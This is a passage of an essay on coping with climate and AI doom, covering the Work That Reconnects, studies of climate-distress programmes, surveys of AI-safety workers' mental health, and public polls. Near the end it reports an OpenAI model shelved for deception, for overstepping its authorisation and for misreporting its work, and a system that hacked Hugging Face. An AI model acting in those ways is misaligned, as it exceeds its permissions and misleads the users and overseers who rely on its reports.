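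Solnit argues from history that protests often take effect late and in ways nobody planned. One of her examples is a member of Women Strike for Peace who felt foolish protesting in the rain outside John F. Kennedy's White House. Years later she heard Benjamin Spock, the famous paediatrician who had become a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, say that his turning point was seeing a small group of women protesting in the rain at the White House.

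The story shows that a protest can matter when it seems useless, but not how often this happens, because nobody tells stories about the protests that had no effect. Uncertainty alone also doesn't justify acting, because effort is wasted on a danger that people can't influence, however uncertain its outcome. Solnit must also assume that what people do helps decide the outcome. Her history makes that plausible for political change, where the outcome consists largely of what people do.

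The climate scientist Kate Marvel rejected hope in a 2018 essay, "We Need Courage, Not Hope, to Face Climate Change". She had no hope that people could reverse the changes already under way. She called hope "a creature of privilege" because it lets comfortable people believe the losses will fall on somebody else. She recommended courage, which she defined as "the resolve to do well without the assurance of a happy ending".

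Solnit and Marvel disagree less than their words suggest, since the hope Marvel rejects includes an expectation that things will turn out well, which Solnit rejects too. But someone who is certain that a glacier will vanish can't use Solnit's argument about it. Marvel's argument still applies, because she thinks people can grieve for what is lost and limit the rest of the damage. The courage she calls for is therefore useful in practice as long as some of the damage is preventable.

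Other causes that may take longer than a lifetime raise similar questions. In *Hope as Human Rights Practice*, Reddy (2025) argues that human rights advocates need some form of hope, but that some kinds can be counterproductive or even dangerous. Reddy also asks whether hope is a skill that advocates can cultivate, as Macy and Johnstone assume.

### How well do these practices work?

Johnstone and Jones say that hundreds of thousands of people have taken part in the Work That Reconnects. Researchers have evaluated it and similar practices with a few hundred people, almost always without a comparison group.

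In the early 1990s Johnstone began to doubt whether his workshops did any good, so he wrote to participants a year after they had attended. About 30 replied. Most described the workshop as life-changing in some way, and about a third said the change was very deep. More recently he surveyed people who had completed the seven-week online course. More than 400 answered, and over 90% of them said the course had significantly strengthened their motivation to make a difference and their belief that they could. But those who answered were only about 3% of the more than 12,000 people who have taken part. People who disliked the course probably stopped watching the videos, so the survey would have missed them. The one-year follow-up is a strength of the first survey, but neither survey measured what people did.

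Two theses give more detailed accounts. Aston (2021), in *The Experience of Eco-Anxiety*, interviewed 13 adults who described themselves as eco-anxious and had attended the Work That Reconnects. They were still anxious but had learned ways to live with the feeling, often with other people's help, and some had made sacrifices and reorganised their lives. One, whom Aston calls Willow, wrote a poem warning against both "the artificial light of hope" and "the dark shadows of despair". Aston had attended a three-day group herself and found it valuable. Eaton (2022), in *Embodied Environmental Justice*, interviewed 11 people connected with the practice, some of whom called it life-saving.

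These interviews show what the practice means to people who value it. They are weaker evidence for Macy's theory, because facilitators teach the theory during the workshop. A participant who later says her pain came from her connection with the world may have reached this view on her own, or she may be repeating what the facilitator told her.

Hart's *Widening Circles of Care*, another small study, followed one group of women activists through ten weeks of drama therapy combined with exercises from the Work That Reconnects. University of Galway researchers interviewed people about Active Hope workshops for a small study called *Active Hope* (2024), but its published summary gives only its aims, not its results.

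A wider search, Pauline Baudon and Liza Jachens's *A Scoping Review of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety* (2021), found only two evaluations of any kind. One evaluated a group that discussed its members' dreams. The group consisted of seven climate activists, according to *Maintaining Resilience and Well-Being in the Era of Climate Change*, and they said they felt better equipped and more motivated to work with others on global warming. The other evaluated Carbon Conversations, in which small groups meet six times to talk about climate change and their feelings about it. Many former participants said in a survey that they had cut their emissions, sometimes radically, but the survey can't show how many would have done so anyway.

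Xue, Massazza and colleagues searched beyond academic journals for *Mental health and psychosocial interventions in the context of climate change* (2024) and found 24 programmes run by organisations. None reported a formal evaluation, though three reported selected positive results of their own.

The most recent review, *Nature‐Based and Community‐Level Responses to Climate Distress in Young People* (Bhupati, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), screened 5,828 studies and kept 11. Ten relied on interviews, written reflections and similar material. They included a study of seven participants in Canadian climate cafés, and feedback from a Good Grief Network programme for teenagers and from Resilience Circles, where young activists support one another to avoid burnout. Another, *Stories of hope created together* (Marks, Atkins and colleagues, 2023), describes a school workshop in which four British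 students shared their feelings and imagined a future worth working for. Participants in these programmes generally reported feeling less isolated and more confident.

Bhupati and colleagues judged the studies to have a low risk of bias overall. That may be fair for how participants experienced a programme, but not for whether the programme changed them. Interviewing people who came to a climate café can't show whether a pleasant afternoon with six other people would have had the same effect.

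The eleventh study, *Effects of a Novel Psychosocial Climate Resilience Course on Climate Distress* (Epel, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), has the best measurements. It evaluated a ten-week course on eight University of California campuses. About 190 students enrolled, and roughly 120 answered the main questions both before and after the course. Each week, students practised meditation or a similar exercise, discussed interviews with experts and planned a group climate project. They also did one of Macy's exercises, writing a letter to the planet in which they expressed sorrow and listed what they would do to help.

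Average climate distress fell from 1.83 to 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5. Students also felt less lonely, more able to cope with their feelings and more able to work with others on a local climate problem. They put more effort into raising awareness. Distress interfered with their concentration, work and relationships as much as before, perhaps because few students had much interference at the start.

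The students also became less inclined to believe that humanity would make the changes needed to prevent catastrophic climate change, with average agreement falling from 3.03 to 2.71. Yet they became less hopeless about the future and less inclined to think that humanity was doomed. Epel and colleagues write that hope increased, but the students' hope for humanity fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Macy and Johnstone would predict this combination of less optimism and more action.

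The study is still weak support for active hope. The course had no control group, the letter was a small part of it, and the students had chosen to take it. They also had to complete a climate project, so some of the increase in awareness-raising may have been coursework. Protests over the war in Gaza disrupted the campuses that term, and their effects are hard to estimate. Five months later, the improvements in distress and mental health had not clearly faded among the roughly 70 students who answered again, but Epel and colleagues do not report whether the extra activity lasted.

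Controlled research on related programmes is only beginning. *A randomized controlled trial of the effect of a nature-based intervention* randomly assigned 86 teenage girls to either weekly messages and a field trip or a control group, and 83 completed the follow-up. *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People* (Fleck, Wasmus and colleagues, 2025) describes a small randomised trial, still at the planning stage, of online training for climate distress. Neither trial tests Macy's method, but the first trial's high retention shows that a trial of it is feasible.

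### Objections and replies

The practice's language puts some people off. *Core Assumptions of the Work That Reconnects*, one facilitator's list of its beliefs, begins "Our Earth is alive" and describes the planet as "our larger body". Shayontoni Ghosh, who leads workshops in India and works for the Work That Reconnects Network, acknowledged on the Mind & Life Podcast that people could take the practice for "a lot of white nonsense". She thinks the underlying work is universal and that facilitators should adapt it. For example, she sees no need to teach people who already live close to nature that they are connected to it.

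Others have changed the method more drastically. Phoebe Tickell, a former scientist whom Macy mentored, found that workshops centred on grief did not work as she wanted inside councils and companies. She developed shorter exercises and turned the Council of All Beings into a decision-making method in which people represent other species. The Natural Hazards Center's *Active Hope Conversation Guide for Natural Hazards Workshop* (2020) reduces the practice to a structured conversation for people who work on disasters. Some people worried about AI have suggested borrowing it too. The book's three steps require no belief about a living Earth. Nobody has compared the secular versions with the original, so it is unknown whether they work as well.

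Some of the practitioners Eaton interviewed complained of "guruism" around Macy, harm that leaders had not addressed, and exercises that drew on Indigenous traditions without acknowledging them. Eaton also notes that many members are white women. A group of facilitators has been revising the exercises since 2017 in response to concerns about racism, though some interviewees thought the wider commitment to social justice was superficial.

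Self-selection is a more serious problem for the evidence. People who give up a weekend to talk about their pain for the world already care about it and probably like talking about feelings. Ghosh says that after each workshop she thinks "this work works every time", but she sees only those who came. A practice needn't suit everyone to be worthwhile, so it can still make sense to offer workshops to people who want them, but that doesn't defend the general claim that unspoken distress numbs people. Johnstone agrees that the practice needs larger studies and says those studies need funding.

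The most important objection for a campaign is that these groups may make people feel better instead of making them act. Tickell likewise warns against wellbeing practices that lack the "moral fire" to protect the world. The objection rests partly on a misunderstanding of climate cafés, whose organisers set out to offer support. Macy's work must meet a harder test because, according to her website, it is meant to make people both willing and able to help heal the world. She told Tricycle that many people she knew through the workshops found Extinction Rebellion "a natural expression" of what they had learned. This shows that some participants act, though they may have been activists before they came.

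Taking action can be a way to manage feelings. Zaremba, Kulesza and colleagues (2022), in *A wise person plants a tree*, interviewed 40 people in Poland who were strongly concerned about climate change. Some felt at times that it was a lost cause, and one way they coped with the hopelessness was to join climate action, including protests.

Having company does not necessarily relieve distress either. In their year-long study of young British activists and volunteers, Thompson and colleagues estimated that feeling more connected to other people accounted for about 13% of the group's gain in wellbeing. They also estimated that connection was associated with slightly more distress about the climate, even though the group's distress did not rise overall. The estimates come from only 96 people, but they are plausible, since someone with friends in the movement has more support and also hears more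 bad news.

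## How people who expect AI catastrophe have coped

People who work on AI risk also get support and bad news from their colleagues, but researchers have studied them far less than climate activists. The most detailed figures come from a 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, a website that offers psychological tools. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, described the results that June on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems.

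### A survey of people in the field

Respondents picked the psychological problems they had experienced from a list, choosing a median of six. The most common were difficulty switching off from work (68%), imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety (54%). Fewer reported loneliness (32%), depression or hopelessness (29%), or fear of their own or other people's deaths (22%). Just over half (52%) said such problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

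Greenberg said that 60 to 110 people answered, depending on the question, and the episode summary, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane*, puts the total at about 80. Even a random sample of 80 would leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on the 45% figure, and this sample wasn't random. Clearer Thinking recruited through an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Its invitation described the survey as being about psychological challenges, which probably attracted people who had such challenges. The survey was also open to people working on climate change, animal welfare and global health, and the published figures combine all these fields.

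The survey may also have missed some benefits of the work. One question asked how hard the work had been on respondents' mental health, and a couple of people complained that they couldn't answer that the work had helped. They wrote that hopelessness had been a serious problem before they started, and that working on the danger had relieved it.

The 29% figure is the survey's closest measure of doomism, but it is a rough one. Greenberg's team put depression and hopelessness in a single option because the two often occur together. A respondent could therefore have chosen it because of depression unrelated to AI, or while still believing that their work might help.

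Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, had also spoken to therapists who mostly treat people working on threats to humanity's survival. They told her that some clients are excited at first to have found such important work, then live in a constant low-level emergency, and later alternate between overwork and collapse. Some eventually decide that nothing they do matters because everyone is doomed. The clients who reach that conclusion are doomists in the strict sense, but we can't tell from the therapists' accounts how common they are.

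### The danger or the job?

A forum user summarised the survey, and another replied that early-career academics report similar strain without expecting the end of the world. The second user had used a chatbot to help collect figures from two international surveys by the journal *Nature*, a pooled analysis of nine studies of PhD students, and smaller studies in Australia and Berlin.

| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
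|---|---|---|
| Overwork | 68% had difficulty switching off | 49% of PhD students described a long-hours culture at their university |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Depression | 29%, including hopelessness | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely, during Covid |
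| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

He suggested that AI safety might have recreated a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. He also thought people in the field had a motive to overlook this, because it is more flattering to be distressed about the fate of the world than about a short contract.

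The comparison is rough, since the questions differ in almost every row. But it shows that the survey's high percentages alone are not evidence that thinking about extinction is unusually damaging. The academics may even be worse off on clinical symptoms, since Greenberg found few people with a disorder.

Another user replied that academia is notorious for poor pay and too few jobs for its PhDs, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, something else must be distressing them, and the danger from AI is an obvious candidate.

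The first user answered that many jobs in AI safety are insecure too. By one estimate, which is probably too low, the field's organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. Yet people who run its training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, has recently accepted 4 to 7% of applicants. When MATS followed up 18 former participants, three were unemployed and six were doing independent research.

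These figures weaken the reply, but they don't show that insecurity causes the distress. Researchers could test this by comparing people who hold the same forecast but have different kinds of contract, and people with the same kind of contract but different forecasts. The two causes may also reinforce each other, since a rejected application is harder to bear for someone who thinks there are only five years left to help. The answer matters because employers can offer longer contracts and reward overwork less without anyone having to settle how dangerous AI is.

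### Finding someone who understands

People who do seek help often have to explain the field first. A coach who works with AI safety researchers wrote that it can take a client most of a therapy session to explain why more computing power matters or how an AI agent works, before they mention being afraid. Friends tend either to need the same explanation or to immediately reassure them that somebody must have it under control. The coach compared this to climate anxiety, where people hear alarming news but are also led to believe it isn't worth discussing. She acknowledged a professional interest in the subject and had found no study of it.

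A psychotherapist with clients in AI safety described several cases, with the details changed. One client, "Bella", became more anxious because her therapist treated her fear of AI as irrational. Greenberg explained on the podcast how this happens. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a common exercise for anxiety is to list the evidence for and against a worrying thought. This often helps someone who fears that a friend dislikes them, but someone who has studied AI risk for years has already considered the evidence and may reach the same frightening conclusion again.

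A therapist who shares the client's forecast might never question it, even when it is more certain than the evidence allows. Greenberg said, "If you're certain that we're doomed, then I would say you're overconfident." A therapist can challenge that certainty without suggesting that the danger is imaginary.

"Alex", another of the psychotherapist's clients, worked for a company trying to slow ageing. He believed that AI would either kill everyone or soon put an end to ageing. His job seemed pointless in either case, so he quit. He also wondered whether to bother saving, exercising or flossing his teeth. Marlon and colleagues found that false hope and fatalism about the climate tend to occur in the same people. Alex's case shows how the two can lead to the same behaviour, because his own efforts played no part in either future he imagined.

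As an alternative to individual therapy, the charity Rethink Wellbeing runs free, peer-guided groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy. It planned to prioritise AI safety workers in the groups starting in November 2026. Based on earlier groups with a broader membership, the charity's own staff estimate that participants could gain four to eight productive hours a week, but people who are feeling better may overestimate how much more they get done.

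Rethink Wellbeing says its problem is reaching people, so a shortage of helpers may not be the main obstacle. One directory for effective altruists lists 80 providers, yet a coach who has worked with the community for nearly five years had received perhaps a dozen enquiries outside conferences. But few therapists already understand AI risk, and a long directory is little help to somebody looking for one of them.

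Friends and family can help without that understanding. Among respondents who had tried them, therapy, medication and talking to friends and family were the remedies most often named as especially helpful. Greenberg suggests telling friends what the work feels like instead of arguing with them about AI, since people who doubt the forecast can still sympathise with someone who loses sleep over it.

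### Taking action and looking away

A longtime volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, tells new volunteers that "action is the antidote to anxiety". He grew steadily more anxious from March 2023, and about a year later he broke down crying in the shower. He then founded a local group in Phoenix, Arizona, and started by handing out flyers because he thought he could hardly get that wrong, even with social anxiety. After one meeting with him, a state representative drafted a bill on AI safety transparency. He still thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon.

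His own experience is more complicated than his slogan suggests. He writes that he is now anxious when he acts and depressed when he doesn't, though the anxiety is about giving presentations and talking to strangers rather than the end of the world. He also tells volunteers in an acute crisis to put getting well first. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem.

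The climate research only partly supports such advice. McLean detected no such relief a month later, and Thompson and colleagues found that climate distress rose before it eased among the young activists they followed. People for whom action made things worse are also less likely to stay in a campaign and advise newcomers.

Rodriguez keeps going with a different argument. She divides the possible futures into three groups: those in which humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, those in which AI was never a serious danger, and those in which effort decides the outcome. She grieves for the first group and then acts as if she were in the third, because that is the only one where she can help. Someone who gives the three groups chances of 60%, 20% and 20% expects a catastrophe, but their work can make a difference only in the third group. Learning that the first group is a little more likely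 would not change what they should do if they are in the third.

The argument is sound only if the third group exists and the person can influence what happens in it. It can also tempt people to imagine a version of that group in which their favourite project succeeds.

In *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, an organiser at PauseAI US criticises people who keep themselves in constant panic, as if that held the danger back. She suspects some of them repeat that there are three years left because they can endure anything for three years. In her experience, they chase viral videos and lose patience with protests, which take years to grow. She would rather they "settle in for the long war" and live well in the meantime. One reader asked whether that meant giving up on scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous soonest. She replied that if nothing productive could work within three years, people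 should spend their time on things that take longer. That is reasonable if nothing could work that quickly, but someone with a plan that could work in two years would have good reason to hurry.

In *Feelings about the end of the world*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) collected reactions from people in the effective altruism community. One friend compared his life to crossing a very high glass bridge. Most of the time he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but when he looks down, vertigo overwhelms him. Another felt low for a couple of months after AI advanced faster than expected. A woman who thinks doom is likely and close stays calm by telling herself that "we will win".

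Hutchinson is most afraid for her young son, who she thinks might not live to grow up. She takes comfort that he is happy now and that AI could greatly extend his life if things go well. She worries that she would break if she looked too hard at the future she expects, and concludes that her duty is helping to improve the world, "not feeling its sadness". She compares this to measuring the sun's brightness with instruments instead of staring at it.

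Macy advised nearly the opposite. She thought people lose energy by shutting out their pain for the world, while Hutchinson thinks she keeps hers by limiting how long she looks at it. Both could be right about different people, and Hutchinson presents her approach as suiting only some readers. She also did some of what Macy recommends by publishing the essay, which she hoped would make others feel less alone. One reader replied that acknowledging a shared struggle had left them feeling more connected and hopeful.

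Avoiding the thought of catastrophe is different from persuading oneself that it won't happen. One LessWrong user stayed calm for years by relying on arguments that language models would never become superintelligent, and began having nightmares when those arguments no longer seemed convincing. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a list of resources updated in 2023, instead recommends cultivating wellbeing that would survive even if the chance of making AI safe fell to zero. Dowd's "post-doom" had much the same aim. Such an outlook would protect a person's peace of mind whatever the forecast, but if the chance were exactly zero, it would give them no reason to keep working on the problem.

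### "Death with Dignity" and a climate activist's reply

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for two decades, published a LessWrong post known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to work out how to align AI with human interests in time. Since survival no longer seemed realistic, he proposed that people aim to die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival.

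Yudkowsky measures dignity on a logarithmic scale, where doubling terrible odds of survival counts as much as doubling even odds, although it adds far less to the chance of survival. Someone who pursues dignity therefore has as much reason to work in either case. The measure can keep a person motivated, but it doesn't make the work save more lives. Yudkowsky didn't entirely abandon the goal of survival, and suggested that with enough dignity people might not die at all.

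One reader wrote that the post had made them cry, and asked how to live with the belief that humanity is doomed. Another said it had finally convinced them to work on alignment, because they could no longer assume that experts would solve it. A third objected that it would make nobody happier or more productive. Some of its defenders thought it helped keep people from losing sight of reality.

A member of Scientist Rebellion answered the reader who had asked for guidance. The member wrote that climate activists had already developed good mental health resources for people facing a huge problem and failing at it, and recommended *Active Hope* and Solnit's *Hope in the Dark*. Some activists had become so depressed that they could not function, and the movement had come to see this as one of the main threats to its work. It responded with training, events and dedicated teams. Members also asked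 themselves which useful activities gave them energy, which harmed them, and how they would have to change their activism to keep it up for another decade.

The activist added that optimism had proved "neither necessary nor even beneficial" for the kind of hope that leads people to act. Macy and Johnstone would agree that optimism is unnecessary, but the claim that it doesn't help goes further, and the activist supported it with the movement's experience, not data. The report that burnout had fallen is also one member's impression. Still, the activist's colleagues were going to prison for their protests, so these methods had at least some use under severe strain.

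People worried about AI have also repeated the climate movement's argument about gloomy messages. In a discussion of *A request to keep pessimistic AI posts actionable*, one commenter said despair and resignation were probably the least useful emotions for facing a collective threat, and compared them to an animal playing dead. The responses to Yudkowsky's post suggest this is true of some readers but not others.

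### What the public fears

Far more people fear AI than work on it. In an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it would probably advance beyond human control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a YouGov survey two months later, only a quarter of Americans thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction.

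On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger supported him and gave his own estimate of the risk as more than 10%. The next day Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". News media around the world covered the story.

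Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The question's wording probably explains the high figure better than Coxon's resignation does. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI "could potentially" threaten survival. In March, before the resignation, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% were concerned that a technology *will* end the human race. Quinnipiac also found little change since March in the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

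Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Some people take this fear to therapists. In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026), a Silicon Valley therapist says that clients now regularly bring up AI, including those who don't work in technology. Such reports can't show how many people are distressed, and they mix fear of extinction with fear of losing a job.

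SmarterArticles asks why a population that expects destruction still goes to work and uses chatbots, which 85% of users in the October poll found at least somewhat helpful. People can sincerely fear AI and still use chatbots, because one person's boycott would hardly slow the companies down. Americans also support policy action, which they would have little reason to do if they thought nothing could be done. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, so at least 59% of Americans must have both worried about human survival and favoured such standards. Another 2026 poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

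### Does the fear serve the industry?

Some critics think the AI industry created this fear. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has spent years setting the terms of the debate. He says technology companies cultivate a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand, and add to it by calling their products dangerous enough to end the world. He also complains that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best how dangerous it is. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) similarly treats a September Politico poll as a sign that the public believes what AI leaders say about their own products.

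Philip Ball is right that building AI does not make someone an expert on the end of the world. Other researchers have made the same objection to a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for forecasts, as though they had privileged knowledge of the future. Companies can also attract investors when people think their products are immensely powerful.

The public's fear, however, does not seem to come from trusting the industry. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% must have distrusted those leaders and still worried about human survival. Coxon's warning was an accusation against his employers, and politicians have used the alarm to demand rules that would restrict them. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen calling for mandatory safeguards and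 testing. If companies were spreading this fear as advertising, any strict regulation it led to would be expensive for them.

The charge also doesn't show that the fear is unfounded. Philip Ball writes that the real counter-argument concerns how the industry frames the danger rather than the probabilities. But the danger is the same size whether a company exaggerates it or plays it down for profit. To judge whether AI could cause extinction, people have to examine what the systems can do and whether anyone can control them.

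The suspicion that they have fallen for marketing can give people already frightened by AI another reason to keep quiet. The coach who described clients' long explanations thinks many clients expect ridicule before they begin, and that this expectation is harder to overcome than a listener's ignorance.

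## Which climate lessons carry over to AI and which do not

The Scientist Rebellion member who recommended *Active Hope* to a frightened reader was passing on one lesson from the climate movement, and other writers have suggested more. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, the campaigner who described how 1.5°C came to be seen as a cliff edge draws five lessons for people working on AI safety. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from the months of alarm after ChatGPT's release, recommends the movement's patience. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren notes that both debates have doomers and feared points of no return, and suspects that both problems now need political will more than new technical solutions.

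Each lesson worked for climate change under particular conditions, and it helps with AI only where the same conditions hold.

### How far the comparison goes

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues for patience by recalling how hopeless climate change once looked. In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did when the essay appeared, and nobody knew how to replace fossil fuels. Campaigners still spent decades building organisations and getting to know politicians, so they had detailed policies ready when the US Congress finally passed a large climate law. The essay recommends that AI campaigners prepare in the same way.

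This plan depends on them having enough time. The writer expected the most serious risks in the medium and long term, but thought AI would probably move faster than climate change, perhaps much faster. Someone who expects a catastrophe within three years can't wait decades for a law. One commenter thought the climate movement was a poor model because it kept announcing deadlines. If young people are told the world has 15 years left, and then reach their thirties in much the same world, they may stop listening. AI campaigners who keep saying there are three years left run the same risk, but sooner.

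The comparisons also list differences that favour AI campaigners. Billions of people emit greenhouse gases, but *Notes from the other existential risk* counts a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two states that matter, at least for now. Many people who build AI openly admit that it is dangerous, while fossil fuel companies rarely admitted this about their products.

Other differences make AI a harder problem than climate change. The campaigner writes that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas AI's benefits could be large, which makes it harder to argue for restraint. The earlier essay describes the cost of AI safety as trivial compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the energy system, with the caveat in a footnote that this leaves out the opportunities lost by going more slowly, which may be the largest loss of all. Clean energy has also become cheap enough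 to spread without much idealism, while a safe AI system may never be cheaper than an unsafe one.

### High estimates and missing consensus

When a forecast depends on what people do, as most AI forecasts do, it helps to separate how bad a harm will be from whether anyone can prevent it. Dahlgren quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who in November 2025 put the chance of losing control of AI at "definitely over 90%". He was describing what would happen if companies could keep launching ever more powerful systems without approval from anything like the US Food and Drug Administration, so his figure is an argument for regulation. Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research thinks an AI takeover is 40% likely. He also says researchers know of about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, that would probably remove much of the problem.

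Even Yudkowsky fits this pattern. He believes that developing advanced AI would inevitably kill everyone, but in a 2023 *Time* article he urged governments to stop large training runs, even at some risk of nuclear war. He would not have accepted that risk if he thought the effort was futile.

UNEP publishes one warming projection for current policies and another for countries' pledges, which shows readers what the pledges would achieve. AI forecasters could likewise give separate probabilities of catastrophe under weak and strict regulation. A P(doom) is usually a single number, which can hide how much the risk depends on policy. Someone who says 50% may mean 80% under weak regulation and 20% under strict regulation, with each equally likely, or may mean 50% whatever governments do. Only the first view gives them a reason to campaign for strict regulation.

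Stuart's advice to tell doomists that they misunderstand the science works less well for AI. Climate scientists broadly agree on how emissions cause warming, and have checked decades of model forecasts against measured temperatures. AI researchers have no comparable record. The estimates Dahlgren cites alone range from 20% to over 90%, though for slightly different outcomes. Fisher (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argues that prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, not about the systems themselves. If he is right, better measurements of today's systems won't quickly produce a consensus.

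Without a consensus, nobody can honestly tell a frightened person that science has shown AI to be safe or that it has shown doom to be certain. Bendell made the second kind of mistake when he treated a methane release that nobody could rule out as though it were sure to happen. It is fair to tell someone in despair about AI that doom is not certain, but this offers less comfort than Stuart's message, because they can accept it and still put the risk at 60%.

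### What comes in fractions

"Every fraction of a degree matters" is true because climate damage increases with warming, and many AI harms also vary in degree. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* cites spam, job losses and automated crime, which grow as AI becomes more capable. A filter that stops only a tenth of AI-written fraud still does some good. The essay concedes one exception, the point at which AI could escape human control, where partial success would bring no benefit.

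For extinction, the closest equivalent would be that every fraction of a percentage point matters. That is true on average, but when the odds are very poor, small efforts may barely change them, and nobody can see the change. Climate campaigners can celebrate each new wind farm, while the essay's example of a success in AI safety is that "another year has gone by without an apocalypse".

Timing is one part of this risk that does come in degrees. Postponing an apocalypse by one year would give about eight billion people another year of life and researchers another year to prevent it, though the essay doesn't count a delay of a few years as a success. People who expect AI to cure diseases can reply that delay would also cause deaths by postponing those cures.

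In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, every group failed when the players didn't know where the threshold was. Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape control, and an AI company is in a similar position to the players, since each step up in capability may add only slightly to the danger while bringing the company customers. An agreed limit might help, even if it were as arbitrary as the essay's example of a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But if companies passed the limit and nothing happened, people might conclude that the danger had never existed, which didn't happen with the 1.5°C limit.

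The campaigner thinks arguments over when human-level AI will arrive repeat the cliff-edge mistake, because she suspects AI won't turn from safe to dangerous at any one point. She would rather look for preparations that help whichever forecast proves right, and was pleased that two groups with well-known, conflicting AI scenarios had found much to agree on. Such preparations make sense, but her suspicion is more plausible for fraud and unemployment than for loss of control, which might follow a sudden leap in capability.

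### Successes to point to

Campaigners who want to pair a threat with collective efficacy need true stories of people who acted together and won. Goldwert and colleagues could tell Americans about a movement that had helped pass a climate law, but AI campaigners have fewer such stories.

A recent candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI decided not to release. It was due in October 2026 and could do more complex tasks without human help than earlier models. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Milwaukee Sun, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

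OpenAI made a sacrifice when it scrapped Astra 6.1. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the news came a day before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The case is therefore good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release. It is much weaker evidence of collective efficacy, because OpenAI seems to have decided alone. Public pressure may have played a part, but no regulator or campaign forced the decision.

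Jackson credits OpenAI but still thinks no private company should make such decisions. Competitors might exploit the delay, and OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model. Outsiders have to take the company's word that it will do so safely. A campaigner could honestly use the story to show that testing works, but not to show that protest works.

Small victories can still build momentum. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* suggests that a law requiring watermarks on AI-generated content would get people used to regulation. Its writer doubts that small wins reduce the pressure for further action, but Hornsey and Fielding found that good news can lower people's sense of risk, which is a reason for some care.

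*Notes from the other existential risk* warns movements against relying on disasters to bring about change. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to far less change than the problem required. To explain why, the campaigner who wrote it cites the writer Roman Krznaric, who argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones. When an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, she saw shock, then the reply that it had been a test with the guardrails switched off, and then a shift to other news. She thinks AI safety has enough ideas but lacks a broad movement.

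Her advice for building one is to talk about what already worries people. In a survey by Anthropic that she cites, 64% worried about losing jobs and 27% about AI going rogue, the least common concern. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, so the ranking depends on how pollsters ask. A coalition that includes people worried about jobs or children would be larger, but it would make extinction less likely only if it won policies that address both those worries and the risk of extinction, such as slower releases. Better unemployment pay would help workers but not help keep AI under control.

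### Relying on others and leaning on them

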